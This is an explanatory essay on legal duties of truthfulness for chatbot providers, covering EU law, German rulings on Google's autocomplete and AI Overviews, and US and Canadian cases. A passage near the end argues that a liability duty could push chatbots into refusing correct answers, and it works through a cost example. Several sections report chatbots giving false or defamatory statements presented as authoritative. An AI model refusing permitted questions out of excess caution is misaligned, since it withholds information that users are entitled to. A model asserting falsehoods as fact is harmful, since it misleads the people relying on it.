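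The Charter's freedom to conduct a business offers another route to a truth duty, since lawmakers can restrict that freedom in the public interest. EU courts have accepted restrictions on how companies market alcohol, for example. This suggests that the EU could impose a proportionate truth duty, but not that one already exists.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, whether or not an error is defamatory. This rule could therefore apply to the wrong birthplace in ChatGPT's pirate biography. It wouldn't apply to ChatGPT's mistake about the GDPR's consent rules, because that statement isn't about an identifiable person.

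### The AI Act and liability rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate and to have their accuracy disclosed in their instructions. A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default. Even a high-risk system that is accurate enough on average can give a wrong or incomplete answer.

Other parts of the Act require providers to ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. Wachter and colleagues point out that this disclosure doesn't show whether an answer is true. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and respect copyright law. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose systemic risks, and their providers must also evaluate the models and mitigate those risks. Regulators might treat misinformation as a systemic risk, but Wachter and colleagues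 doubt that they would include careless speech.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some claims against AI companies easier to prove. Wachter and colleagues expected it to be of little help, because a claimant would still have needed to show a breach of duty and a concrete harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not merely for acquiring a false belief. The draft that Wachter and colleagues examined allowed compensation for non-material harm, such as pain and suffering, only when that harm resulted from one of those four.

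Even when bad advice causes an injury, a claim may fail because, under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In a 2021 case brought against the publisher Krone-Verlag under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. A patient who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin might argue that the chatbot was badly designed because it didn't ask about other medicines. It's unclear whether a court would treat that as a defect in software or as bad information. The shop owner would have no claim for her mistaken belief about consent.

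The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, shields companies from some liability when they only host other people's content. Wachter and colleagues, following Hacker and colleagues, argue that a company whose model generates the content doesn't get this protection. Such a company also isn't subject to the duties that large platforms have to limit misinformation. Wachter and colleagues thought a search engine that added a language model might lose its protection too, and a German court has since reached that conclusion.

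### From autocomplete to AI summaries

Wachter and colleagues' preferred precedent is a German case that began in 2011. The chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when someone entered his name, though neither suggestion had any basis in fact. He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice found in 2013 that the suggestions infringed his personality rights.

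The court reasoned that users expect some real connection between a name and the suggested words, even though it knew that autocomplete drew on other people's searches and wasn't designed to state facts. It held Google responsible because Google's own program made the connection. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider couldn't avoid responsibility just by explaining that its model predicts likely text.

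The ruling is limited because it protected the chairman's reputation, and most careless answers don't threaten anyone's reputation. It also required Google to act only once it knew about a problem, and then to prevent similar ones. Google didn't have to filter suggestions in advance. A duty that starts with a complaint works poorly for subtle errors, because readers won't report errors they don't notice.

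In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had sued because summaries linked them to scams and subscription traps. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and denied Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives hosts and search engines. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

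Some of the false claims in Google's AI Overviews didn't appear in any of the pages that the summaries cited, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. An earlier German ruling had protected search engines partly because they can't investigate what other websites say. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the Munich court found Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone. The court also declined to apply the autocomplete precedent in Google's favour. Wachter and colleagues saw that precedent as a route to liability, but it had apparently become part of Google's defence, probably because it required Google to act only after a complaint.

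The publishers had complained to Google in a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February, and then through its online form. LG München I records that Google replied on 24 February by asking for more information. The ruling therefore leaves some doubt about how a court would treat an unreported error, although direct liability doesn't normally depend on notice.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the summary made sense by itself and gave no sign of being unreliable, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the court also said summaries would be useless if readers had to check them all. This is close to Wachter and colleagues' view that a general notice doesn't stop an answer from seeming true.

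In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia gave much more weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist didn't believe the claim. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

The Munich decision is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google said it would appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) places it alongside a Berlin case decided days later and describes an emerging debate over publisher liability. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the Munich decision and a second German decision both treat a provider as liable in principle for an AI output, as if it had written the text, when readers would understand the output as the provider's own statement.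 The courts applied this principle differently.

This principle could apply to any subject, but someone still needs a legal claim. The Munich ruling concerns statements that unlawfully damage a company's reputation. In Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, Bonk (2026) cites a study in which about 9% of AI Overviews were wrong, and the linked source failed to support 56% of the correct ones, so about half of all the answers were correct but unsupported. These would count as careless speech under the 2024 definition, but a defamation claim against a true statement would normally fail.

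A Canadian case from 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, comes closer to ordinary careless speech. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The error was neither defamatory nor obvious to the customer. But he had a contract with the airline and could prove a specific loss, whereas someone who gets a one-sided history of a war from a general chatbot usually has no such contract or provable loss.

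### What the proposed duty would require

Because these laws do not address most careless speech, Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty to minimise it. The duty would cover providers of general-purpose models, specialised models and commercial products built on them. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with "ground truth" and draw on a wide range of representative sources. They would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this.

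On especially contentious topics, providers would consult local stakeholders so that answers reflect a range of views. The public would also take part in decisions about fine-tuning, retraining and safety rules, so that companies don't decide privately what counts as true or acceptable. Wachter and colleagues call OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" grants a step in the right direction, but insist that such programmes be open to the public.

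Procedures such as a citizens' panel could help decide which accounts of a civil war an answer should include, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether the GDPR always requires consent, because the answer is in the law. A simple vote would also recreate the problem that Wachter and colleagues want to solve, which is that models treat the most common opinion as true. Their emphasis on plural sources suggests that they want public involvement to protect minority accounts, but they don't explain how a panel would settle disagreements.

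The proposal also leaves out much of what a working law would need. It doesn't name a regulator, set a standard for compliance, specify penalties or say who could sue. These omissions are reasonable in an academic proposal, but they make its costs hard to estimate.

If careless speech is inevitable, no provider could meet a duty never to produce it. A duty to take reasonable steps to minimise it would let a regulator examine how a provider tested its model, handled known errors and showed uncertainty. It would also fit the idea that carelessness is a fault in a company's conduct.

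In the University of Oxford's announcement, Wachter says current incentives favour reducing developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. A legal duty could change those incentives, particularly for faults that don't affect user satisfaction.

### Objections and replies

One objection to a legal duty of truthfulness is that a government with the power to define truth could use it against its critics. Wachter and colleagues reply that no public or private body should be the sole arbiter of truth, and that the duty they propose concerns how providers gather and justify claims. Courts already judge truth in defamation and advertising cases. But a court usually considers one statement, with evidence from both sides, whereas a rule about training could affect millions of answers at once. The risk of abuse is greatest in countries where the state already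 controls the media, and democratic procedures would offer little protection there.

A legal duty to make models truthful could restrict freedom of expression. The law protects people who make honest mistakes, and careless speech usually harms no one's legal rights. Although a model isn't a person with a right to speak, companies have rights, and users have a right to receive information. Requiring developers to test models and disclose uncertainty would interfere with expression much less than penalizing individual false statements.

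The vagueness of the standard is probably the most serious practical problem, because a company needs to know in advance what the law requires. Regulators could start with faults that are easier to verify, such as citations that don't support their claims. They could also cover only those omissions that would probably change a reasonable reader's decision. These limits would make the duty easier to enforce, but they would leave out some of the subtle bias that motivated it.

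A poorly designed duty could also make chatbots too cautious. Suppose a correct answer earns a provider 1 cent, a wrong one costs it 99 cents in expected liability, and a refusal costs nothing. The provider then gains from answering only when the model is more than 99% likely to be right. Users would lose many correct answers, including some on sensitive history, one of the harms Wachter and colleagues describe. To prevent this, a duty would have to count unnecessary refusals as failures too.

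Under existing duties, advertisers, lawyers and doctors remain responsible for what they publish or do with a model's help. These duties work reasonably well when a professional can check the model's answer and faces consequences for getting it wrong, but they do little for members of the public who can't check it. For example, a shop owner who asks for consent unnecessarily because of a model's answer may not break any rule, so no sector regulator would have a reason to step in.

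Extending sector duties to specialised products seems the better place to start. A medical chatbot could follow existing clinical standards, and a regulator could test it on a known set of tasks. This would avoid much of the argument about truth in general. But it would leave out general-purpose chatbots, which are the main source of the collective harm that Wachter and colleagues fear.
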